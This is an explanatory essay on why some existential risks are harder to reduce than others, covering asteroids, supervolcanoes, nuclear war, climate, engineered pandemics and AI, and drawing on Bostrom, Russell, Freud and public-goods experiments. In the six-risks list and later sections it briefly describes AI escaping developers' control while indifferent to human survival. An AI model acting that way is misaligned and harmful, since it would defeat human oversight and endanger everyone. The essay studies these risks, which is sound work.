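# Why some existential risks are harder to reduce than others: human motives, coordination and technical difficulty

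## What makes an existential risk hard to reduce

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) note in *Extinction of the human species* that, besides extinction, the term covers an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and some more exotic dystopias.

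A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide. It differs from an existential risk in that humanity might still recover, and the term is used more loosely. In *Global Existential Risks*, the political scientist Pielke quotes the definition in the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization". In a lecture from the Australian Treasury (2026), a minister illustrates the difference with economic output, which falls and then rebounds after a recession, a flood or a war, but would not rebound after extinction.

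Philosophers still disagree about exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks, among other questions, whether to measure the loss in expected value or in lost potential, and whether to judge it before or after the fact. The answers make little difference to a comparison of how hard the risks are to reduce.

### Six risks

RAND (2024), a research organisation, assessed six threats for the US government, as the 2022 law required. The same six work well for comparing how hard risks are to reduce, if "severe pandemics" means engineered pandemics. The figures below come from ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's review.

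- **Asteroids.** A ten-kilometre asteroid probably caused the mass extinction of 66 million years ago, and the chance that one wider than a kilometre hits in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000.
- **Supervolcanoes.** Eruptions on the scale of Toba, 74,000 years ago, come once in anything from 60,000 to 6 million years.
- **Nuclear war.** Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, and one modelling team puts the deaths from a war between Russia and the United States at over five billion, though another expects much less soot.
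- **Climate change.** Warming brings drought, flood and famine, with some chance that feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost carry it much further than the central forecasts.
- **Engineered pandemics.** Someone could make or modify a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature and release it, by mistake or on purpose.
- **Artificial intelligence (AI).** The most discussed fear is that developers lose control of a system that plans better than people do and is indifferent to whether they survive.

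Several of these risks are much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause human extinction, and they think nuclear war is unlikely to do so directly. Two prominent authors rate the direct extinction risk from climate change as very low, while others complain that hardly anyone has studied the worst cases. Published judgements of the risk from engineered pathogens range from "extremely low" to 1 in 30 this century. But a small risk can still be hard to reduce, and modest effort might be enough to reduce a large one.

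RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a summary of the US assessment, describes the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes as steady or falling and the other four as rising because of human activity, with governance and coordination among the drivers. These trends don't show that the human-made risks are harder to reduce, since a risk can grow either because efforts to reduce it fail or because nobody has made much of an effort.

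### Three things people mean by "hard"

Some existential risks are hard to reduce because nobody knows how. No one has a proven way to stop a supervolcano from erupting. There is also no reliable method of alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend) that works for systems far more capable than people.

Sometimes people know how to reduce a risk, but nobody will pay for it, or they can't agree on who should. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research group at Oxford, gives the standard explanation that reducing these risks is a global public good, so individual nations tend to underinvest in it. If a country with 4% of the world's people pays for an asteroid survey that protects everyone equally, it bears the whole cost and gets 4% of the benefit. Economists call this a collective action problem because each country does better by leaving the job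 to others, though all would be better off if all contributed.

Work to reduce a risk can also go unfunded because people misjudge the risk. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that psychological habits and political pressures lead people to misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophes. He distinguishes this from the tragedy of the commons, in which each user has a reason to run down a shared resource. Societies can learn from experience to manage a commons, but they have no such experience of a catastrophe that has never happened. Two countries might therefore both neglect the asteroid survey, one because it hopes the other will pay and one because it has never taken asteroids seriously, and solving the first problem would not solve the second.

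Agreement to reduce a risk can be as hard to get as money. *Does Homo sapiens need a recipe for survival?*, an essay on climate and history, uses game theory, international relations theory and public choice theory (the economic study of political decisions) to argue that no enforced international agreement will solve climate change. It predicts something close to the worst official scenarios for the next two or three centuries.

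Finally, a risk can be hard to reduce because somebody is working against the solution. The owner of a coal mine loses money if the world stops burning coal. A government that thinks its nuclear weapons keep it safe will resist giving them up, and a terrorist group will look for a way round each new safeguard. This opposition is easy to confuse with a refusal to pay, but the two differ in how the party would feel if someone else solved the problem for free. The country that skimped on the asteroid survey would be delighted, but the mine owner would still object because the mine would lose business.

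### The single-person test

Robert de Neufville, a writer associated with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thought that a single person with all of humanity's knowledge and abilities would find nuclear war and environmental catastrophe fairly easy to avoid ("One Cannot Live in the Cradle Forever", FQXi essay contest, 2014). But humanity consists of billions of people with different interests and different hopes for the future. Most of them gain little by making sacrifices to lower the risk of extinction, and each would rather someone else made them. Many powerful institutions also want to protect investments that social change would make worthless.

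To see why a risk is hard to reduce, we can imagine that a single person controlled how everyone responded to it. Any difficulty that person would still face is technical. The rest comes from people wanting different things or failing to act together.

If humanity were a single person, much of the difficulty of dealing with climate change would disappear. That person would still have to replace the power stations and find other ways to make steel and cement, which is a big job, but they would pay all the costs and get all the benefits, with nobody to free-ride on. The problem of nuclear war would disappear almost entirely, since one person has no enemy, and only dismantling the warheads would remain. The asteroid problem would barely change, because the person would still have to find the asteroid and push it off course, and would avoid only the argument over who pays. Being a single person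 would not help at all against a supervolcano.

The test of imagining humanity as one person isolates the technical difficulty only if we assume that this person wants to survive and acts accordingly. In the contest's discussion thread, a reader named Tom objected that humanity has a large capacity for hurting itself, and that this isn't easy to stop. De Neufville agreed. The objection has merit, because individuals smoke, put off seeing the doctor and do things in anger that they regret. Merging humanity into one person removes rivalry and free-riding, but it doesn't remove fear, temptation or short-sightedness.

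An existential risk is technical when it would stay hard to reduce even if everyone wanted to reduce it and acted together. Other risks are rooted in motives, meaning they persist because people want, fear or profit from what causes them, even when they know how to stop them.

A humanity that acted as a single person could choose never to engineer a dangerous virus or build an AI system it might lose control of, though it would have no such choice about asteroids. If giving up the technology counts as a solution, the risk from AI looks like a matter of motives, because a unified humanity could decline to build it. If that humanity wants the benefits of very capable AI, it still has to solve the alignment problem. People who disagree about whether AI is really a technical risk are often disagreeing about whether abstaining is an option.

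The test also identifies what kind of difficulty a risk poses, but not which difficulties are greater. If de Neufville is right that a single person could easily avoid nuclear war, then the difficulty of avoiding it lies in human relations. That difficulty may not be greater than the technical difficulty of stopping a supervolcano, and billions of separate people may still be able to overcome it. De Neufville said only that the greatest challenges "may be political".

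### Where the risks come from

A finer sorting comes from Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They start from the observation that people generally avoid and discourage things that hurt them, so any serious risk must have some way of getting past that ordinary caution. For human-made risks they ask how many people it takes to set the harm going, and whether those people foresee it or intend it. The line between "few" and "many" falls somewhere around a hundred thousand or a million people, and most plausible risks sit well to one side of it. (The paper also classifies risks by how they spread and how they might reach everyone, to match its three layers of defence.)

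| Class | How the danger gets past prevention | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | The cause lies outside human control | Research to find hazards, understand them and eventually make them rarer |
| Unseen | A few people try something new without realising it could do great harm | Risk-management norms; regular scanning for new dangers |
| Accident | A few people know the danger, and a fault or mistake sets it off anyway | Safety rules, fail-safe design, insurance, or giving up the technology |
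| Malicious | A few people want to cause the damage | Work against extremism; technical and institutional controls |
| Latent | Many people do something whose harm is delayed or indirect, so they learn of it late | Risk-management norms; regular scanning for new dangers |
| Commons | Many people know of the harm and carry on, because they fail to coordinate | Institutions and customs that support cooperation; a political voice for future generations |
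| Conflict | Many people harm others deliberately, usually as a means to some other end | Institutions and customs that support cooperation |

Asteroids and supervolcanoes are natural risks. The other four are harder to classify because the name of a risk identifies what does the damage but not how the damage starts.

Nuclear war is an accident if a government starts it because a faulty warning system reports incoming missiles, and a conflict if it grows out of a conventional war. Better sensors would help prevent false warnings but do little to prevent escalation. An engineered pandemic is an accident if the pathogen escapes from a laboratory and malicious if terrorists release it. It would also count as a conflict risk if a state used the pathogen in a war, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that leading states have run major biological weapons programmes in the past.

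Climate change began as a latent risk, as asbestos did on a smaller scale, because people burned large amounts of fossil fuel for many decades before they understood the effect on the climate. It is now mostly a commons risk, because people know the effect and carry on. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still class part of it as latent, in case the climate proves more sensitive than expected.

AI has also changed category. In 2020 the paper called it an unseen risk, on the ground that nobody knew of a machine learning algorithm that could behave in the way people feared. By 2023 many leading technologists had signed an open letter putting extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad. Under the paper's definitions, harm that the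 people building a technology foresee but don't intend is an accident risk, deliberate misuse is a malicious risk, and use in war is a conflict risk. The fit is still awkward, because although the developers are few enough to count as a small group, their situation has the structure of a commons if each presses on because the others do.

The remedies in the table roughly match the three meanings of "hard": more knowledge for natural, unseen and latent risks, more cooperation for commons and conflict risks, and defence against an opponent for malicious ones. The match is only rough because the scheme classifies risks by who creates them, and the people who could reduce a risk may be different. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that where the world does too little prevention, the cause is probably a commons problem, whatever the origin of the risk, and that free-riding can block a good policy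 after someone has designed it. For example, asteroids are a natural risk, but paying for the telescopes to find them is a collective action problem. Rockström, Denton and colleagues (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, include asteroids among their five risks, alongside climate change and weapons of mass destruction, and all the contributors call for better global governance.

### Tractability

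Researchers who set priorities among problems use tractability to compare risks that are hard in such different ways. A problem's tractability is the share of it that a given proportional increase in resources, usually a doubling, would be expected to solve.

Suppose a risk stands at 1 in 1,000 and the world spends $50 million a year on it. If spending $100 million would bring the risk down to 0.9 in 1,000, doubling the spending would remove a tenth of the risk. Suppose doubling would also remove a tenth of a second risk, on which the world already spends $5 billion a year. The two risks are equally tractable, but the second doubling costs a hundred times as much. This is a difference in neglectedness, which is about how few resources a problem now gets, and so how large a proportional increase each extra dollar makes.

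On this definition, a risk that nobody could ever eliminate may still be quite tractable if the next doubling removes a decent share of it. The claim that we will never abolish war is therefore a weak reason to call nuclear war intractable. In practice, hardly anyone knows how large that share would be. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, says it lacks a strong understanding of how extra funding would reduce global catastrophic risks.

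### Five views

With so little measurement to go on, people fall back on arguments about what kind of difficulty matters most. Five views compete.

1. Risks rooted in human motives are the hardest, because emotion, economic interest and failures of coordination remain after the engineers have finished.
2. Incentives and treaty design decide the outcome, so the same self-interested states can succeed under one set of rules and fail under another.
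3. Technical difficulty can matter more than motive, since goodwill achieves little where nobody knows what works.
4. Technology can reduce risk without changing motives, by making catastrophes less likely or less harmful while people go on wanting what they want now.
5. Nobody can sharply rank these risks by tractability, because each mixes several kinds of difficulty and the returns to further effort are so uncertain.

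Much of the disagreement is over empirical questions. One is whether human motives can change within decades, which would make the risks rooted in them easier to reduce than they seem. Another is whether anyone can contain the hostile intent behind nuclear war and engineered pandemics without removing it. With AI, people disagree about how much of the danger comes from rivalry and profit and how much from the alignment problem, which would remain even if the rivalry ended. There is also disagreement about whether reductions in any of these risks last, since governments can rebuild the weapons they dismantle and let their treaties lapse.

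## The view that risks rooted in human motives are the hardest

The case for this view grew out of writing about war. In 1932 the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, invited Albert Einstein to choose a problem and a person to discuss it with. He wrote to Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, and asked whether anything could free humanity from war.

In *Why War?* (1932), his exchange with Freud, Einstein calls the administrative side of preventing war simple. Nations could set up a court to settle every dispute between them and agree to obey it. But a decade of sincere attempts had failed, and he concludes that strong psychological forces are at work. Rulers crave power and resist any limit on it, and in every country a small group makes money from selling arms. The ruling class also controls the schools and the press, but Einstein doubts that propaganda alone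 can explain why ordinary people, who stand to lose from a war, join in so eagerly. He supposes that they have a normally dormant appetite for hatred and destruction that leaders can easily arouse.

Freud agreed, believing that people have one kind of instinct that preserves and unites and another that destroys, and that nearly every action mixes the two. He saw no use in trying to get rid of aggression. He thought people could only divert it, for instance by strengthening the emotional ties between them, and he feared that such methods would work too slowly. The argument depends only on aggression being common, lasting and easy to stir up, not on Freud's "death instinct", which has few defenders today.

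Bertrand Russell's Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?* (1950), gives a fuller list of motives. Russell argued that people have some desires that nothing can satisfy. One is acquisitiveness. He once took in two Estonian girls who had nearly starved in a famine, and they spent their free time stealing potatoes from the neighbours even though they now had plenty to eat. He considered rivalry a stronger motive, because many people will accept poverty if it ruins a competitor. Vanity, he said, grows as people indulge it. He thought love of power outweighs all of these in the lives of important men, and that it grows as they gain power. He also listed fear and hate, which he thought did more than ideology to drive the Cold War.

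His most surprising claim is that people aren't selfish enough. Modern war leaves even the winners poorer, so if people pursued their own interests, "the whole human race would cooperate". Anyone who tries to prevent a war by offering both sides a better deal assumes that both want one, but a government that would rather see its rival ruined may turn it down.

At a Harvard event in 2009, an interviewer asked the biologist E. O. Wilson whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. According to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, he replied, "Yes, if we are honest and smart," and then described the real problem as "paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". This is more a slogan than an argument, but it explains why old motives might pose a new danger when combined with modern technology. The kind of rivalry that could kill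 dozens of people when it arose between Stone Age bands could kill billions between nuclear powers.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers compared war with an asteroid or a supervolcano, so further argument is needed to show that motives make a risk harder to reduce than technical difficulty does.

1. The motive keeps producing the risk after each fix. A treaty can ban one weapon, but the rivalry that led states to build it remains, and they will look for an advantage elsewhere. In a 1945 speech on atomic energy, which the EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes, Russell argued that making war rare was not enough and that the world had to abolish great wars altogether.
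2. People adapt to get round safeguards. An asteroid doesn't change course because astronomers have built a telescope, but a smuggler changes route when the police set up a checkpoint.
3. Those best placed to act often gain from the danger. Only the governments that have nuclear weapons can give them up, and those governments value them.
4. One defector can be enough. If a hundred laboratories could each publish the recipe for a dangerous pathogen, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would publish is 63%.

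If this is right, reducing a risk rooted in motives means holding off an opponent for as long as the motive lasts. A technical solution is more durable. For example, a method for deflecting asteroids will work just as well in a thousand years.

The steps don't apply equally to every risk. The fourth is very strong for engineered pandemics and weak for climate change, because one country that keeps burning coal adds only its own share of the warming. The second matters most against terrorists and hostile states. The third explains more of the difficulty of climate change, since many of the firms and governments that could cut emissions earn money from fossil fuels.

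### Emotion, economic interest and coordination failure

The word "motive" covers three mechanisms that work differently.

Emotion can make people act against their own interests. Russell's example is the German Kaiser, whom the British government allowed to attend a naval review at Spithead in order to impress him. He went home wanting a navy as good as that of his grandmother, Queen Victoria. Russell blamed all the later troubles on this one thought, which is surely an exaggeration. But if the Kaiser wanted ships because his relatives had them, a favourable trade agreement would not have changed his mind. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes a different emotional pull, which he feels himself. Scientists find it exciting to discover that something immensely destructive is possible, and he quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson on "the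 glitter of nuclear weapons".

Economic interest can motivate people to do dangerous things even when they have no strong feelings. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their yearly income, but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world. Suppose people then became much more altruistic, so that it took 2% to tempt them instead of 1%. The change would prevent disaster only if the saving were between 1% and 2%. These numbers are guesses, but they show why a general improvement in people's characters might do little to reduce a risk that people profit from creating.

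Coordination failure can trap people who feel no hostility and would gladly give up the profit. In *Planet in Peril* (2022), the historian Michael Bess finds the same excuse in the history of fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI: if we don't build this, someone else will, and we will be at their mercy. In 1942, physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but calculated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had found a 1% chance of disaster that ten more years of study could have settled. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait.

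We can tell the mechanisms apart by asking what would happen if everyone could trust everyone else to stop. The leaders of the bomb project would stop too, and be relieved, but the owner of a coal mine would still want to sell coal and the Kaiser would still want his navy. Coordination failure therefore depends much less on what people want than on their situation, so it is the weakest part of the case that motives are the root of the problem. Bess thinks people can overcome it by gradually building stronger global institutions. He points out that the countries of Western Europe, after centuries of war, formed a partial union in about four decades after 1950.

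Real cases combine these mechanisms. During the Cold War, each superpower feared and hated the other, arms manufacturers profited, and neither side could safely disarm alone.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom offers the most developed modern argument that ordinary human motives could be fatal. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

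- Policing is too weak to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- Global governance is too weak to make states cooperate reliably when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

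He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. The hypothesis is therefore about global catastrophic risk, which includes catastrophes that are not existential.

The danger of a new technology depends on how many people can use it, what their motives are and whether police can stop them. Making a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to make one from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, some would use such a bomb out of hatred, for extortion, under a delusion or just to see what happened, and no existing police force could catch them all.

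Other technologies could make ordinary governments the danger. If a state could destroy its rival's weapons and escape retaliation by striking first, two governments that both wanted peace might still go to war because each feared the other would attack. Better policing inside each country would not help, because the governments would be the ones attacking. In a third case, which Bostrom calls "worse global warming", many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons such as money and convenience, and the combined damage is catastrophic.

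He also allows for a technology with a hidden flaw, which people would use even in a well-coordinated world because they had misjudged the risk. Human motives don't cause the danger in that case, so he doesn't attribute every danger to them.

Bostrom doubts that making people less destructive would help much against a weapon that anyone could build. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such a weapon to cause mass destruction, would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. This is because nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. The number might be one or a million, and he treats each tenfold range as about equally likely.

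Suppose that a thousand people would use such a weapon, and that the number needed to cause a catastrophe is between one and a thousand. If half of them changed their minds, the world would be safer only if the number needed was above 500. If that number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, the chance that it is above 500 is log 2 ÷ log 1,000, or about 10%. With a million destructive people and a range from one to a million, halving their number removes about 5% of the risk.

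In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed size. He thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise many of its members, so opposing totalitarianism would shrink it. This is plausible, but his main illustration is a character in a science fiction novel, which is weak evidence. On Bostrom's assumptions, the group would also have to shrink a great deal to lower the risk much. Cutting it from a thousand people to a hundred would remove only about a third of the risk.

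Bostrom concludes that only far more effective policing, probably with constant surveillance, and much stronger global governance could protect the world against black balls in general. He acknowledges that a tyrant could use such powers, and he doesn't say whether the protection would be worth it. He also leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which technologies that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even if policing and governance stay as they are. If this hypothesis is true, humanity could survive with its present motives for a very long time.

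### Four levels of failure

Bostrom looks for weaknesses in the world order as a whole. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) looks more closely at how efforts to prevent or limit a catastrophe fail, and distinguishes four levels of failure: individual, interpersonal, institutional and beyond institutional.

One of the paper's examples is a pandemic that starts with an accidental release from a laboratory. At the individual level, a researcher may lack skill or misjudge the danger. At the institutional level, the laboratory may have too few staff or reward the wrong behaviour. Beyond any single institution, perhaps nobody monitors laboratories properly or enforces the rules. The paper gives no example of an interpersonal failure in a laboratory, but one might be a junior researcher who notices a broken seal and doesn't dare tell a senior colleague.

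The 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan was a local disaster, but it shows how motives can weaken an institution. The authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had to promote it, and people moved back and forth between the regulator and the companies. Avin and colleagues think this arrangement was bound to produce conflicts of interest, and that groupthink made matters worse. They imply that the remedy is to change the institution, for instance by separating the regulator from the promoter, without requiring officials to become less ambitious.

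Their account partly supports the argument from motives, because self-interest can undo good work at several levels, so a careful researcher may still work in a reckless laboratory. But it also weakens the argument, because a shortage of staff or a lack of skill is not a motive, and money or training might fix it. If failures like these cause much of the risk of a laboratory leak, that part of the pandemic risk may be fairly tractable.

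### Does motive explain too much?

The motives that create these risks also lead people to reduce them. Fear leads states both to build weapons and to negotiate limits on them. A company that wants money will sell coal or solar panels, depending on which is more profitable. Russell thought that love of power was behind most scientific discovery as well as a great deal of tyranny, and that its effects depend on a person's abilities and on the social system. If the same motive can produce both the danger and the remedy, knowing the motive behind a risk doesn't tell us how hard the risk will be to reduce.

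The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made a similar complaint about theories of war. E-International Relations' *Is War Primarily the Product of 'Human Nature'?* quotes his point that a fixed human nature cannot explain both war and peace. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz also denies that an innate lust for power is enough to cause war. He argues that the structure of international politics affects what states do and what results.

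But structural explanations can have the same fault. Waltz notes that many historians blame the First World War on two closely matched alliances, and many blame the Second on some states failing to form an alliance that could match the stronger side.

Someone who thinks motives are the main obstacle could fairly reply that motives can make risks hard to reduce even if they are the same everywhere, just as gravity is constant and is a large part of why rockets are expensive. But something else must then explain why some risks are harder to reduce than others. The best candidates are who gains from the danger and how soon, who suffers the harm, and how many people have to agree before anything changes. The argument from motives is more convincing when it is narrowed to these factors. It is also closer to the rival view that incentives decide the outcome, because laws, taxes and treaties can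 change who gains.

Freud's own letter also suggests this. He thought that law had replaced much of the violence within communities because the weak united against the strong, and he did not think they had first lost their aggressive instincts. He and Einstein both believed that a central authority with real power could prevent war between states, but states would not hand over that power. On this account, human motives are an obstacle to adopting the remedy, but the remedy would work without changing them.

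### The wish to survive

Almost everyone also wants to live, which complicates the argument from motives. Freud counted self-preservation among the instincts that preserve and unite. Seven years before the Second World War began, he hoped that dread of a future war, together with cultural change, might end war before very long.

The record since the bombing of Nagasaki in 1945 is more encouraging, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since then. But scholars disagree about how much of this was luck. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites Waltz and the political scientist John Mueller, who think nuclear war has always been very unlikely. If they are right, the wish to survive may have restrained both governments throughout.

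The wish to survive is surely as deep as rivalry or greed, but it doesn't always make people safer. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, nearly everyone would want it deflected because they want to survive. But the wish to survive barely affects whether someone drives less to limit climate change, because that choice has almost no effect on their own safety, and it doesn't deter terrorists who are willing to die.

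Between armed states, the wish to survive can itself cause the danger. A government that expects an attack may strike first to save itself. Even short of war, its defensive preparations can make its neighbours feel threatened and arm in turn, a pattern known as the security dilemma. How bad this gets depends on what each side believes about the other. Bostrom remarks that even a weapon that gave an advantage to whoever struck first would be much less alarming if the states that had it felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

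## The view that incentives and treaty design decide the outcome

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear weapons while backing the same campaign to eradicate smallpox. The campaign succeeded, and a few years later governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That agreement also worked, but governments have done much less about greenhouse gases. A constant human nature can't explain these differences, just as Waltz argued that it can't explain why there is sometimes war and sometimes peace.

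The economist Scott Barrett looks for the explanation in the incentives that each problem creates. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he argues that whether countries supply a global public good depends on the nature of the good, the differences between the countries, and the strategy they adopt. Differences between countries can help, as in UN peacekeeping, where the permanent members of the Security Council pay most of the cost and in return decide which operations go ahead.

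A government can force its citizens to pay taxes, but there is no world government to force countries to contribute. Barrett concludes that international agreements have to be self-enforcing, which means each country must do better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. The countries that share the euro, for example, agreed to punish members that overspent, but the system broke down in late 2003, when the threat of punishment turned out to be empty.

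### Types of public good

Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods by whose effort decides the result. Four of his types matter most for catastrophes.

Some public goods need only a single best effort. In *Why we need to focus on global public goods* (Resources), Barrett imagines that astronomers find a massive asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years. He is confident that somebody would pay to deflect it, because a country would gain even if it paid the whole bill. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly is less sure, and points out in *Book Review* (2009) that free-riding can still leave such goods short of money. Both could be right about asteroids. A country facing certain destruction has an overwhelming reason to act, but countries have much less reason to pay for a telescope when nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

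A weakest-link good depends on the country that does the least. Eradicating a disease is the standard example, because a virus that survives in one country can spread back to all the others.

When a public good depends on aggregate effort, only the total contribution matters. Anomaly notes that Monaco could ignore climate change without much effect on the result, whereas it could ruin a disease eradication campaign by not taking part. But larger countries are also tempted to treat their own contributions to limiting climate change as negligible. Barrett calls limiting climate change the hardest global public good to supply.

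Mutual restraint means countries agree not to do something, such as testing nuclear weapons. A single violation can undo it, as a single outbreak can undo an eradication campaign. But a state that breaks an arms agreement usually wants the weapon, whereas a country that fails to eliminate a disease usually wants to succeed and lacks the money or doctors, so other countries can help.

Real problems often fall between the types. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001), co-written by the economist Todd Sandler, studies "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones also help, and "better-shot" goods, for which the largest contribution counts most. Its examples include dikes, disease control and protection against computer viruses. The paper suggests that countries can do better by following a leader or a shared signal than by choosing separately.

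Reducing a single risk can also involve several types of public good. Keeping dangerous pathogens inside laboratories is close to a weakest-link problem, but a single company could develop a vaccine for everyone. Self-interested countries may therefore be willing to deal with part of a risk that looks hopeless as a whole.

### How uncertainty changes the game

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost each of ten countries 50, that each unit of effort to prevent it costs 1, and that the countries avoid it only if their combined effort reaches a threshold. If everyone knows that the threshold is 100, and nine countries have contributed 10 each, the tenth can pay 10 to avoid losing 50. Even a purely selfish government would pay, because it would end up 40 better off.

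Everyone giving nothing is also stable, because a country acting alone would have to pay 100 to save itself 50. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player wants to do its part if enough others do theirs. The countries need to reassure one another, which they can do by talking.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 150, so that the average is still 100. Once total effort has passed 50, each further unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. On average, this saves the ten countries 5 between them, so as a group they should go all the way to 150, at 15 each. But it saves the country that provides the unit only 0.5, which is less than the unit costs, so selfish countries contribute nothing and the catastrophe happens. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by holding back whatever the others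 do, but all are worse off when everyone holds back.

Whether giving is worthwhile depends on the width of the range. If the range ran only from 80 to 120, each unit would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points and save its giver 1.25 on average. That is more than the unit's cost of 1, so giving would again be worthwhile. In this example, giving stops being worthwhile when the range is wider than 50, which is the loss to one country divided by the cost of a unit.

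Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If each country might lose anything from 25 to 75, the average loss is still 50, and a government that bases its decisions on the average loss would make the same calculation.

A larger loss does strengthen the incentive to give. If each country stood to lose 200, giving would be worthwhile even if the threshold could lie anywhere from 50 to 150. This is encouraging for existential risks, where the loss could hardly be greater, but only if governments count the full loss, including the loss to people not yet born, and believe the catastrophe could really happen.

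### Testing it on students

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of four versions of a game. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group bought too few, each member lost about €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but pledges weren't binding. The researchers didn't tell the students that the game was about climate change.

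When the players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of the ten groups succeeded. In each of the two that failed, one player had given far less than promised. Another ten groups knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all of them succeeded. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no group avoided the loss, whether or not the players knew how large it would be. Sixteen of those 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance.

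Players with an uncertain threshold promised more than players with a known threshold, but contributed less. When the loss was fixed, the average group with an uncertain threshold proposed 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77, while the average group with a known threshold proposed 152, pledged 147 and bought 151.

This is good evidence that motives alone don't decide such outcomes, because the students came from the same population and a single rule change took them from usually succeeding to always failing. Selfishness doesn't fully explain the results either. The theory predicted that players with an uncertain threshold would buy nothing, but their most common choice was to buy exactly the ten cheap chips. People were willing to contribute to the group when it cost them little, but these contributions weren't enough to reach the threshold.

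Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the width of the range in a further test with 500 students, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Their model predicted that cooperation would break down once the range exceeded about 16 chips.

| Possible threshold (chips) | Prediction | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | Success | 8 |
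| 145 to 155 | Success | 4 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) |
| 140 to 160 | Failure | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | Failure | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | Failure | 0 (one group had a 7% chance) |

The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results, so the two papers probably share those groups. Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. This suggests that better science would do little for cooperation until it narrowed the uncertainty about the threshold to below the point where that collapse occurs.

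Barrett and Dannenberg also tested naming and shaming, which the Paris Agreement of 2015 relies on to make countries keep their climate pledges. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, naming and shaming led players to set a higher target and pledge more. But most then gave less than they had promised, and barely more than players who didn't face it, so it did little to prevent the catastrophe.

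Countries meet repeatedly, though, whereas these students played for real only once. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six, with each player able to see what the others had given so far. Of the groups that knew they needed $120, 90% reached it. When the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% of groups gave that much, but the groups' average chance of avoiding the loss was 42%, far better than in the one-round game.

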